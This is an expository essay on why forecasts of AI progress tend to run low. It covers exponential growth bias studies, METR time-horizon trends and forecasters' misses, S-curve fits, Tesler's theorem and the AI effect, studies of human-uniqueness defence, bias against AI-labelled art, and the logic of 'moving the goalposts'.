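These results also show that "people think in straight lines" is only a rough description. When a series was shrinking, the students' guesses didn't fall too fast and soon drop below zero, as a straight line would. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) argued that a polynomial fits people's guesses better than Wagenaar's weakened exponential. A polynomial can curve upwards, but an exponential eventually overtakes it. On either account, people can expect growth to speed up and still greatly underestimate it.

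A participant in the pollution task could reasonably have expected the trend to break. The index had risen almost fiftyfold in four years, and someone who lived in such a place might expect the government to step in long before it reached 22,000. The experimenters scored every answer against a pure exponential, so they would have counted that participant as biased. Better evidence comes from cases where the right answer isn't hypothetical.

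### Debts and an epidemic

Compound interest is one such case. Someone who leaves a $1,000 debt unpaid for ten years at 20% a year might add $200 for each year and expect to owe $3,000, but they would owe $6,192. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked exponential growth bias to household finance in 2009. Teichman and Zamir, who cite their work, argue that the bias leads people to borrow too much and save too little, and helps explain why they join pyramid schemes. People also borrow and undersave for other reasons, such as impatience, so financial behaviour alone is weak evidence of the bias.

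Most people don't know they have this problem, and a calculator won't help them if they misunderstand what to calculate. Participants in the experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?* could earn money for correct answers, but they still strongly overestimated how accurate they had been.

In *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan reported an experiment in which people estimated the total effect of several years of economic growth. About 90% of participants answered too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and double the true value. Caplan took this as support for his view that non-economists are too pessimistic about the economy. Despite knowing about this bias, he expected too little of ChatGPT's successor, GPT-4, which passed his midterm, although nothing shows that exponential growth bias caused his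 error.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test people's intuition on real growth that everyone was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first study, participants estimated the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because participants were estimating past cases, the low guesses can't be explained by an expectation that the epidemic was about to slow down.

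Participants remembered growth over a week they had just lived through as flatter than it was. If people make the same mistake with AI, the bias could help explain why they overlook progress that has already occurred, as well as why they forecast too little.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and the researchers attribute the difference to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus. So the size of the error depended on more than mathematical intuition. People who dislike AI, or distrust the companies that make it, might underestimate its growth too.

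### What reduced the error

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their estimates, but they may simply have used the doubling time they had just been given.

The third study avoids this problem. Everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. One group answered at once, while the other guessed the number at three-day intervals along the way. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from the method alone.

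Graphs with a logarithmic scale also help. Equal distances on them stand for equal ratios, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines precisely and with little bias but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. Logarithmic scales, cleaner data and better knowledge of mathematics all reduced the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports similar results from 122 people who each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and late in the epidemic, and were more accurate on logarithmic scales.

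People who follow AI closely often see METR's time horizons on a logarithmic chart, where the trend is a straight line that is easy to extend. If exponential growth bias explains low AI forecasts, these people should underestimate progress less than those who know AI only from using it or from the news.

### From epidemics to AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, so the link between exponential growth bias and low AI forecasts is still a hypothesis. Writers who make the link are reasoning by analogy, though plausibly, since the bias turns up with pollution, interest, economic growth and disease. Researchers could easily test the link directly by showing one group METR's time horizons with a label explaining what they are, and another group the same numbers without a label, then asking both to predict the next year. If both groups guessed equally low, exponential growth bias would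 be a good explanation. If only the first group guessed low, the cause would be something people believe about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers some indirect evidence. The public's forecast that AI will manage eight-hour tasks in 2037 implies a doubling time of about 4.6 years. If the real figure is six months, roughly METR's pace between GPT-3 and GPT-5, the public's β in Wagenaar's formula would be about 0.11, with α equal to 1. That is between the values he found for numbers and for graphs, so the public would be underestimating growth about as much as his subjects did. The match could easily be a coincidence, though, since people may have picked 2037 only because it sounded distant, or because they had good reasons to expect a stall.

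The bias can't explain every low forecast. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a score of 13% can double fewer than three times. Exponential growth is therefore the wrong model for benchmark scores except at the very start. The bias also doesn't explain the AI Digest's revenue forecasts, which were far too low even though many respondents multiplied rather than added.

### Schrittwieser's version of the argument

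In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published a widely read blog post titled *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He began with the early weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although the case numbers already implied one. He argued that people were making the same mistake with AI. They see a model make errors when it writes a program and conclude that AI won't do such work at a human level for a long time, if ever, without considering how well models did the same work a year or two earlier.

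His positive evidence was METR's trend and GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He extended these trends to predict that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

Whether the first prediction was too cautious depends on the success rate required. A model passed eight hours on METR's 50% measure in February 2026, well ahead of his date, but the best model was still at 1.5 hours on the 80% measure in April. An employer who wants a day's work done without supervision would presumably care more about the 80% figure.

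Schrittwieser argues both that AI progress is exponential and that people overlook it, and these claims need separate support. METR's measurements are the reason to believe the trend is exponential, and the comparison with COVID-19 explains why people might overlook it.

### How Cotra's forecast went wrong

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is about as unlikely as anyone to overlook exponential growth. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

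Some weeks later METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low, and went back over her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had relied on a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, which took her from 5 hours to 20. Because progress might have sped up recently, she then raised her answer to 24. She hadn't worked out what the faster rates implied. When she did, she got very different answers from the same starting point:

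| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | about 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | about 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

Cotra accounted for compounding, but she chose a growth rate too close to the long-run average. Her forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about 5.3 months. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months in 2025, it grew by about 4.5 hours that year, from a little under half an hour to about 5 hours. A linear forecast would have added another 4.5 hours, giving 9.5 hours for the end of 2026, which Opus 4.6 had already passed by METR's estimate.

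Cotra may still have underrated how much the choice of doubling time matters. A small change in it makes a large difference after a few doublings, and people seem to be bad at judging this too. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele asked people how many cases they would avoid by slowing an epidemic, and separately how many cases there would be at each speed. About two-thirds of one group and three-quarters of another gave a number of avoided cases that was smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. Cotra took the faster doubling time seriously but raised her forecast by only 20%, when that rate would have more than doubled it. This error is related to exponential growth bias but subtler, and the step-by-step remedy of writing out each scenario would probably have caught it.

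Cotra thinks she would have done better to use the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'. But like Todd, she couldn't know in January whether the faster growth would last. A single year also contains few record-setting models, so a growth rate estimated from it is noisier. She now guesses that the horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of 2026 if anyone can measure it.

### Is the growth exponential?

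Growth that looks exponential may be the beginning of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the inflection point, at which growth stops accelerating. Long before *t*₀, this formula gives almost the same values as an exponential with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*r*. At *t*₀ itself, the curve has reached *K*/2, while the exponential that matched it at the start has reached *K*. The two differ by only a factor of two even at the inflection point, so it takes precise measurements to tell them apart in time.

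*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the University of Pennsylvania preprint that the Foundation for American Innovation called exponential blindness. It looks for such a bend by fitting a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art. METR's own researchers had said that a curve of this kind would put the inflection point far in the future. The fitted curve put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

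The two teams got different results partly because they measured error differently. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds barely counts, and the last few models largely determine the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues reported an average squared error of 27 for the logistic, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They also measured the fit on the same 15 models they had used to draw the curve.

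The simple S-curve was wrong almost as soon as its data ended. The foundation had already pointed to two later models that kept to METR's trend, and the curve's shape makes the problem worse, because a logistic levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Cotra puts the best horizon in November 2025 at about two hours, so the curve can hardly have been above two hours at its inflection point that June, which means a ceiling of about four hours. The newest model in the preprint's data came out on 19 November 2025. Opus 4.5 came out five days later with a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 then reached about 12.

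The preprint also contains a better version of the idea, in which a model's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its skill at reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI began to train explicitly with its o1 model in 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve. The fitted curve for basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, but the one for reasoning was not projected to do so until June 2026, so Opus 4.6 doesn't refute this version. The preprint proves that if several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, the product grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate as each component levels off, and becomes flat after the last one does.

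On this account, METR's trend has lasted because a new technique arrived as gains from an old one were running out. Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that this will happen again. The past decade gives some support for that assumption, as the paper acknowledges, but doesn't guarantee it. The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible, and its stated aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to replace them with a rigorous forecast of its own.

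### The limits of METR's tasks

METR's measurements used to be good enough to show that a forecast was wrong, but they are becoming less useful as models improve. The original study covered 170 tasks from three collections: 66 small steps in software work, a mixture of problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and a set of open-ended research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. METR found that an exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon on these tasks, but the early part of an S-curve would also fit an exponential closely.

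The uncertainty around the newest models is much larger. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. The lower end is about where METR had already placed Opus 4.5, and the upper end is beyond every forecast Cotra calculated. A single measurement this uncertain can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve at its inflection point if the two differ only by a factor of two. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the figure to about 12 when it corrected a bug in its statistical model.

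The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models still fail. The updated collection has 19 tasks that METR thinks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four on all six attempts. METR measured how long people take on only five of the 19, and the other times are estimates. Cotra expects her colleagues to struggle to create tasks long enough to measure models through the rest of 2026.

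The length of longer tasks would also stop being a good guide to their difficulty. Cotra points out that 10,000 easy sums might take a person 83 hours but are no harder than one sum. METR chose tasks whose parts depend on each other, so they can't be split up this way, but a month-long software project is easier to divide. If most long projects are really collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might complete projects of almost any length by dividing them among copies of itself. The horizon would then rise faster than exponentially without a matching leap in skill. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since someone still has to divide the project well.

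The trend also comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly software and related research and leave some details for the model to work out. Cotra notes that on tasks with extremely precise instructions, such as writing a compiler, AI agents have already completed, imperfectly, work that would take a person weeks or months. So a system's time horizon depends on the kind of work, and the doubling time for one kind may not hold for another.

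### When to extend a trend

Exponential growth eventually stops. Teichman and Zamir give the example of a virus that runs out of people to infect, and *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes that a logistic curve may be the better model over the long run. During the pandemic, growth slowed within weeks. The United States had about 200,000 known infections at the end of March 2020. If they had kept doubling every three days, as they had when Lammers and colleagues ran their studies, there would have been 6.4 million by the middle of April. There were well under a million, largely because people changed their behaviour. Ignoring the doubling time was a disastrous mistake in early March, but a month later, extending it for another two weeks would have produced an estimate many times too high.

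The more doublings a trend has lasted, the further someone can reasonably extend it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled nearly ten times. A one-year forecast at the rates in Cotra's table adds about 2 to 3.5 doublings, which is a modest step beyond the evidence. A ten-year forecast adds 17 doublings even at the slowest of those rates, which implies that models will complete tasks that would take one person nearly four centuries of full-time work. Nobody has tasks that long to test models on, and it isn't clear what the prediction would mean.

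Predictions should also account for what keeps the growth going. An epidemiologist who predicts that cases will slow down can point to immunity or a lockdown, and someone who predicts that AI progress will slow down should be able to name a comparable cause. Ge and colleagues do this when they argue that the cost of scaling up basic models had become prohibitive and that gains from reasoning would also run out. All exponential growth ends eventually, so that fact alone doesn't help predict when. Likewise, someone who expects the doubling to continue for five more years should be able to say where the next technique, or the money for larger models, will come from.

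For forecasts a year or two ahead, the trend is usually the best starting point, and the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to it. It is also safer to forecast with several plausible growth rates than with one. Cotra's figures ranged from 16 to 54 hours, and a forecast covering that whole range would have made the uncertainty about 2026 obvious.

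## Tesler's theorem and the AI effect

Someone can extend a trend in AI correctly and still deny that it shows progress toward intelligence, if they stop counting each ability as intelligence once a machine acquires it. People who write about AI call this tendency the AI effect. They often sum it up with a remark by Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who developed the early text editor Gypsy at the research centre PARC in the 1970s. The best-known form of the remark is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

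Tesler gives a different wording in *CV*, a page on his own website, where the line is "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and is dated to about 1970. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and that when a machine or an animal can do something, these people conclude that it must take something other than intelligence.

### Who said it first

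The misquotation goes back at least to 1979, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributed it to Tesler in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the idea to 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited his fellow researcher Bertram Raphael with saying that AI was a collective name for problems that nobody could yet solve properly by computer. Wikipedia's *AI effect* dates Raphael's remark to 1970, about when Tesler says he made his. We can't tell which came first, because Tesler's date is approximate.

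Raphael's remark reads as a description of what AI researchers work on, not a complaint. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, did complain in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking. Those critics were judging the machine's mind, as were the people Tesler described.

O'Toole lists ten more versions from the 1980s, many of them anonymous. In one, something isn't AI if it's useful, and in another, if you can understand how it works. Several recent books credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with saying that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. The earliest such attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. In O'Toole's list, Tesler's own wording first appears in 2017, quoted by the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

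These sayings show what people in and around AI believed about their field's reputation. They are mostly jokes and complaints, and researchers who wanted credit for their successes had a reason to repeat them. We can't learn from them how often people changed their minds about what intelligence is.

### Two readings of one remark

Tesler's correction matters because it changes the subject from the label of a field ("AI is whatever hasn't been done yet") to what people value in themselves ("Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet").

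Optical character recognition turns a picture of a printed page into text that a computer can search and edit. Researchers once considered it a core problem in AI, but came to treat it as standard engineering when it became reliable. If only the label has changed, a bank clerk whose scanner reads cheques no longer thinks of the scanner as AI, but may still believe that reading takes intelligence. If Tesler is right, the clerk has changed her mind about reading. She used to think it took intelligence to recognise a letter in any typeface, but now she calls that matching shapes and says that the intelligent part is understanding what the page means.

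Speech recognition has had a similar history, and most people who dictate a message to their phone probably think of it as a feature of the phone. This fits the misquoted version well, but it fits Tesler's version less well. Nearly every small child can pick out spoken words, so people may never have regarded it as an intellectual achievement. Speech recognition counted as AI for decades because engineers found it very hard, and people could later stop calling it AI without thinking less of the human ability.

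Conversely, a company may sell a dictation program as "AI-powered" to customers who don't believe it is intelligent. So how people use the term "AI" can't establish what they think intelligence is, but writers who quote the wrong version of Tesler's theorem often use one as evidence for the other.

### Successes that leave the field

Part of the AI effect requires no bias. Early AI researchers wanted computers to factorise polynomials and to differentiate and integrate formulas. As O'Toole recounts, they made such good progress that the subject stopped being part of AI and became a branch of the design and analysis of algorithms. McCorduck called the general pattern an "odd paradox", in which the fields that used working programs absorbed them, leaving AI researchers with the problems they hadn't yet solved.

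The AI effect could lower forecasts. Suppose researchers work on ten problems and solve six, which are then reclassified as part of other fields. Someone who looks only at what is still called AI sees four unsolved problems, so the success rate appears to be 0% instead of 60%. If that person uses this record to predict whether researchers will solve the next problem, the prediction will be too low, even though the reasoning is sound and the person has no bias against machines.

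Whether the AI effect occurs depends on who benefits from the label. During the "AI winters", when the field had a poor reputation, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it put people off. Companies now use it widely in their marketing, and O'Toole concedes that the old attitude may be obsolete. This change looks more like commercial sense than a fixed habit of mind. A forecaster who counts everything now sold as AI will find many successes.

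The linguist Emily Bender would reject the question of what properly belongs to AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. If she is right, no one could have removed optical character recognition from AI, because AI was never a well-defined category. The arithmetic above still works, because it requires only that forecasters *believe* they are looking at the record of a single field.

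### Explained, and so not intelligent

A second mechanism is that people credit a program with intelligence when it does something impressive, then withdraw the credit once they learn how it works. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people tend to regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. Benoît Monin, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, has noticed the same response to recent systems. He says in Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that people keep dismissing each new advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching". He objects that people also learn by imitation and rely on shortcuts that are far from objective reasoning.

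Sometimes an explanation is a good reason to think less of a program. If its answers turn out to come from a stored list, for example, it hasn't solved the problems. The mechanism is a bias only if people withdraw credit because they have been given an explanation, whatever it contains.

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. In it, 529 people rated the mental capacities of ChatGPT and various other beings. Some read a news story that described language models in human terms, and others read one that used a computational metaphor. The framing didn't change how much of a mind people thought the models had. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a conference poster and a metaphor in a news story explains very little. But if a mechanical description were enough to make a system stop seeming intelligent, the computational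 metaphor should have had some effect.

Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below human adults. On experience, meaning the capacity to feel, they rated it below everything except robots. They seem to have readily granted a machine a fair amount of thought while denying it feelings, which is evidence against the view that people refuse to credit machines with thought.

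### When people see too much

In a much older case, people knew they were dealing with a simple program and still responded to it as a person. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what the user typed into a question. If someone wrote that her boyfriend had made her come here, ELIZA asked whether her boyfriend had made her come here. Weizenbaum found that users soon began to credit the program with understanding and motives, and he was alarmed that such brief exposure could produce what he called "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

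Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there. Hofstadter, who had helped spread Tesler's theorem, later wrote about this opposite error. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, though it is only displaying a fixed string of characters.

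People can fall for the ELIZA effect even when they know how the program works, which counts against the idea that an explanation dispels the impression of a mind. But it is disputed whether ELIZA's users were really fooled. The sociologist Sherry Turkle reported that some users tried to trick the program into exposing itself, while many more avoided questions that would confuse it, to keep up the illusion. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a professor of computational media, argues that long conversations with ELIZA usually turn into play. Someone playing along hasn't formed a mistaken belief about what computers can do.

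In the more recent *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated many different AI systems. Of these, they held a self-driving Tesla most morally responsible for harm, rating it level with a chimpanzee. This shows that people don't always reserve moral agency for humans.

The ELIZA effect and the AI effect could both be real, and the same person might be charmed by a chatbot one day and dismiss it as autocomplete the next. But the two effects push judgements of AI in opposite directions, so the AI effect can't by itself explain why forecasts have more often been too low than too high.

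### Defending human uniqueness

Tesler's explanation was that people want to remain special. Erik Santoro, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Monin tested a similar idea. They became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, and they noticed that people discussing its wins sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by contrast with groups they don't belong to. Santoro and Monin thought AI might have become such a group.

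They began with 20 human attributes, half of which they thought people shared with AI. Simmons gives the full list:

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
| --- | --- |
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
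| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. As they had expected, the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, including doing computations and remembering things, which computers had done far better than people for decades. Perhaps respondents took these to mean more than arithmetic and storage. If not, they were underestimating machines that already existed.

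In the main experiment, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read either an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

There were five studies in the series, with 5,111 participants in total. Santoro and Monin considered whether the result came from thinking of something non-human in human terms, or from participants giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. In the last study, they dropped the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the ratings still rose. The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure, but the change may be small, because with hundreds of people in each group even a slight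 shift can be statistically significant.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers say that people gave higher ratings only to the attributes they assumed AI couldn't yet emulate.

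Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the effect Tesler described. In Tesler's account, people who hear that a machine can use logic decide that logic isn't intelligence. Santoro and Monin's participants continued to value logic and came to value love more. They were asked only what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. The results support the motive Tesler proposed, since people do seem to respond to AI by emphasising what sets them apart, but they don't show that people redefine intelligence.

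The studies also took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing as news of AI's achievements increased. In their summary, the two researchers were less sure, and asked whether people might get used to such news and stop feeling any need to respond.

### Evidence that uniqueness gives way

At least one later experiment points the other way. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after they saw a language model's responses. According to pilyoung, writing under the same title, the 133 participants read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions. Afterwards they rated their own agency and experience more highly, but were less inclined to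 think that either was unique to humans.

If people automatically defended human uniqueness, the second rating should have risen. It fell, even for the ability to feel, though a chatbot's answers to hard questions are little evidence of feeling. The study was small, and people may answer a question differently the second time regardless of what happens in between. pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, suggests that people protect their view of their own minds and worry instead about humanity in general.

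The Stanford results can still be right, because Santoro and Monin asked how *essential* a trait was to being human, while Jacobs and colleagues asked how *unique* it was to humans. Breathing, for example, is essential but not unique. Someone who reads about AI could come to see feelings as more essential to being human while becoming less certain that only humans have them.

*AI-induced dehumanization* found that after encountering humanlike machines, participants judged other people to be less human. When the machine had abilities incompatible with being human, participants instead saw a contrast between humans and machines, much as social identity theory would predict. So whether AI leads people to distinguish humans more sharply from machines seems to depend on which machine they have in mind.

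### The same picture with a different label

The most consistent evidence of bias comes from art. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments in which 1,708 people judged artworks labelled as made by AI or by a human. People liked the same work less when they thought AI had made it. They also considered it less creative and consequently felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed creativity was uniquely human.

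Other researchers have found the same pattern in creative writing and art. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report that people persistently devalue creative writing by AI. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the bias as extremely difficult to overcome. Alwin de Rooij combined nearly 200 effect sizes from earlier studies of images and found, according to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, that knowing an image came from AI changed even how people saw its colour and brightness. People's opinion of a work can also affect who they think made it. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who loved a piece of AI-generated art thought a human had made it.

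Someone who marks down every poem labeled as AI-written will have a lower opinion of AI's poems than someone who reads them blind. Readers who assume that the best poems are by people won't notice when AI wrote one. Both habits are plausible ways to underestimate existing AI systems, at least in the arts.

It is less clear that people are defending humanity when they do this. Millet and colleagues found a stronger bias among people who believe that only humans can be creative, and inferred that AI art threatens their worldview. But people with that belief would be inconsistent if they called a machine's painting highly creative, whether or not they felt threatened. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, which tested the effects of labels on 2,965 people, builds instead on research into people's general reluctance to rely on algorithms. A buyer may also reasonably want a picture to be a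 person's work, just as people prefer an original to a perfect copy.

These experiments also don't show anyone redefining creativity, because they compare two labels at one moment, while the AI effect is a change over time. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) looked for change directly by counting how often "creative AI" appeared in Google Books and a collection of online news, compared with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". They found that the use of "creative AI" rose sharply in books from about 2017 and has risen recently in the news too.

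If people were narrowing the concept of creativity to exclude machines, we would expect writers to avoid the phrase "creative AI". Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that some writers may have used it to deny that AI is creative, or to report the debate neutrally. It can also mean AI for creative work, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine. Their counts stop in 2022, so they miss nearly everything written since ChatGPT appeared. At most, the counts suggest that writers have become more comfortable putting the two words together.

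The theorists who exclude machines from creativity haven't necessarily changed their standard either. Many of them hold that a creative act has to be intentional. In 2010, long before AI could paint anything on request, the philosopher Berys Gaut defended this condition with the example of someone who knocks over some paint, which happens to land on a canvas as a beautiful and original picture. He argued that this person was lucky, not creative. Pearson and colleagues think the condition should be dropped, partly because people now call AI creative although it has no intentions. Whether or not they are right, they are proposing a new standard, while a philosopher who still holds Gaut's view has kept the old one.

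### From definitions to forecasts

No study seems to have tested whether people who redefine intelligence go on to forecast less progress. This is a large gap in the explanation, because most of the low forecasts on record didn't depend on how anyone defined intelligence. For example, superforecasters predicted scores on the MATH benchmark in 2022, and someone who thinks algebra takes no intelligence could still have predicted those scores correctly.

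Definitions might affect such forecasts indirectly. A forecaster may believe that machines have solved only the problems that don't require "real" intelligence, and that the remaining ones do. That forecaster will expect progress to stop just beyond the latest success, and will revise the expected stopping point after each new success. Solved problems that no longer count as AI also make the field's record look shorter, which could have a similar effect. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither appeared in the written explanations that Epoch AI read for the Cybench forecasts.

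Definitions matter much more when the forecast itself is about intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) asked researchers for their criteria for intelligence, whether they considered current language-model systems intelligent, and whether future systems built on similar technology would be. One respondent answered with a "weak intelligence" in mind that doesn't require consciousness. Another didn't think intelligence was a useful concept for assessing people, animals or machines. Two researchers could agree about everything a system will be able to do in 2030 but disagree about whether it will be intelligent, because only one of them requires consciousness. It would be a mistake to read that researcher's "no" as a forecast of slow progress.

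People who feel that AI threatens human uniqueness may even have high expectations of it. Santoro and Monin's participants rated love and humour as more essential to being human after they read that AI was advancing quickly. An article about a technology that wasn't improving would presumably not have threatened them. Asking participants to predict next year's score on an AI benchmark would have shown whether those who reacted most strongly expected less of AI or more.

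The AI effect better explains a different error, the failure to notice progress that has already happened. Someone who stops counting reading, dictation and algebra as intelligent once machines master them will conclude that machines have achieved nothing intelligent. They would conclude this however fast machines improved, so it isn't evidence about the pace of progress.

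## When changing the test is justified

People who replace a test of intelligence after a machine has passed it may be protecting a conclusion, or they may have found out that the test was a poor one. Their opponents usually assume the worse motive and accuse them of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a stated test with a harder one, after a machine has met it, in order to keep the same conclusion. Written out as an argument, the accusation is:

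1. A critic says that any machine that passes a certain test is intelligent.
2. A machine passes the test.
3. The critic still denies that the machine is intelligent, and names a harder test.
4. Therefore, the critic is evading the evidence.

The premises are often false, and even when they are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the critic may have learned something from how the machine passed.

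The charge of moving the goalposts requires that the same critic set both tests. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 thinks it is too quick to say that "we" keep moving them, partly because "we" refers to many people. Suppose ten sceptics each name a different test, and each concedes when a machine passes it. Once machines have passed six of the tests, only four sceptics are still arguing, and all four point to things that machines can't do. An observer who doesn't track who set which test will see sceptics retreating from test to test, although none of them has changed their standard.

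Changing the test is also justified if the critic never offered it as sufficient for intelligence. Many tests check only for something necessary, the way a pilot has to be able to read an instrument panel to fly safely, though plenty of people who can read one can't fly. Someone who said in 1990 that computers couldn't even beat the world chess champion wasn't promising to call a computer intelligent once it did.

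This defence has a cost, though. If failing a test counts against a machine, passing it has to count in the machine's favour, at least a little. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount. If *I* means that the machine is intelligent,

P(*I* | pass) = P(pass | *I*) · P(*I*) / P(pass)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a machine is intelligent at 20%, is certain that an intelligent machine would pass the test, and gives an unintelligent one a 30% chance of passing. The overall chance of a pass is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. If the machine fails, the sceptic's estimate that it is intelligent drops to zero. If it passes, the estimate rises to 45%, so the sceptic can still doubt that the machine is intelligent, but less than before.

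Now suppose engineers explain how the machine passed, and their method needs no intelligence. The sceptic concludes that an unintelligent machine always had a 90% chance of passing, not 30%, and the probability that this machine is intelligent falls from 45% to 22%. The sceptic has learned that passing the test is weak evidence of intelligence, and has good reason to look for another test. Someone who raises the 30% to 90% just because a machine passed, without finding out how, deserves the accusation of moving the goalposts.

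### A machine that could only play chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon anticipated the dispute in 1950, before any computer had played a full game of chess. He wrote that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Chess was a reasonable test at the time because, as Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* points out, the only known chess players were people, who can also think about everything else.

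Hofstadter, who helped to spread Tesler's remark, is one of the few people who fit the premises of the accusation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess. In 1996, when Deep Blue first played Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping wings.

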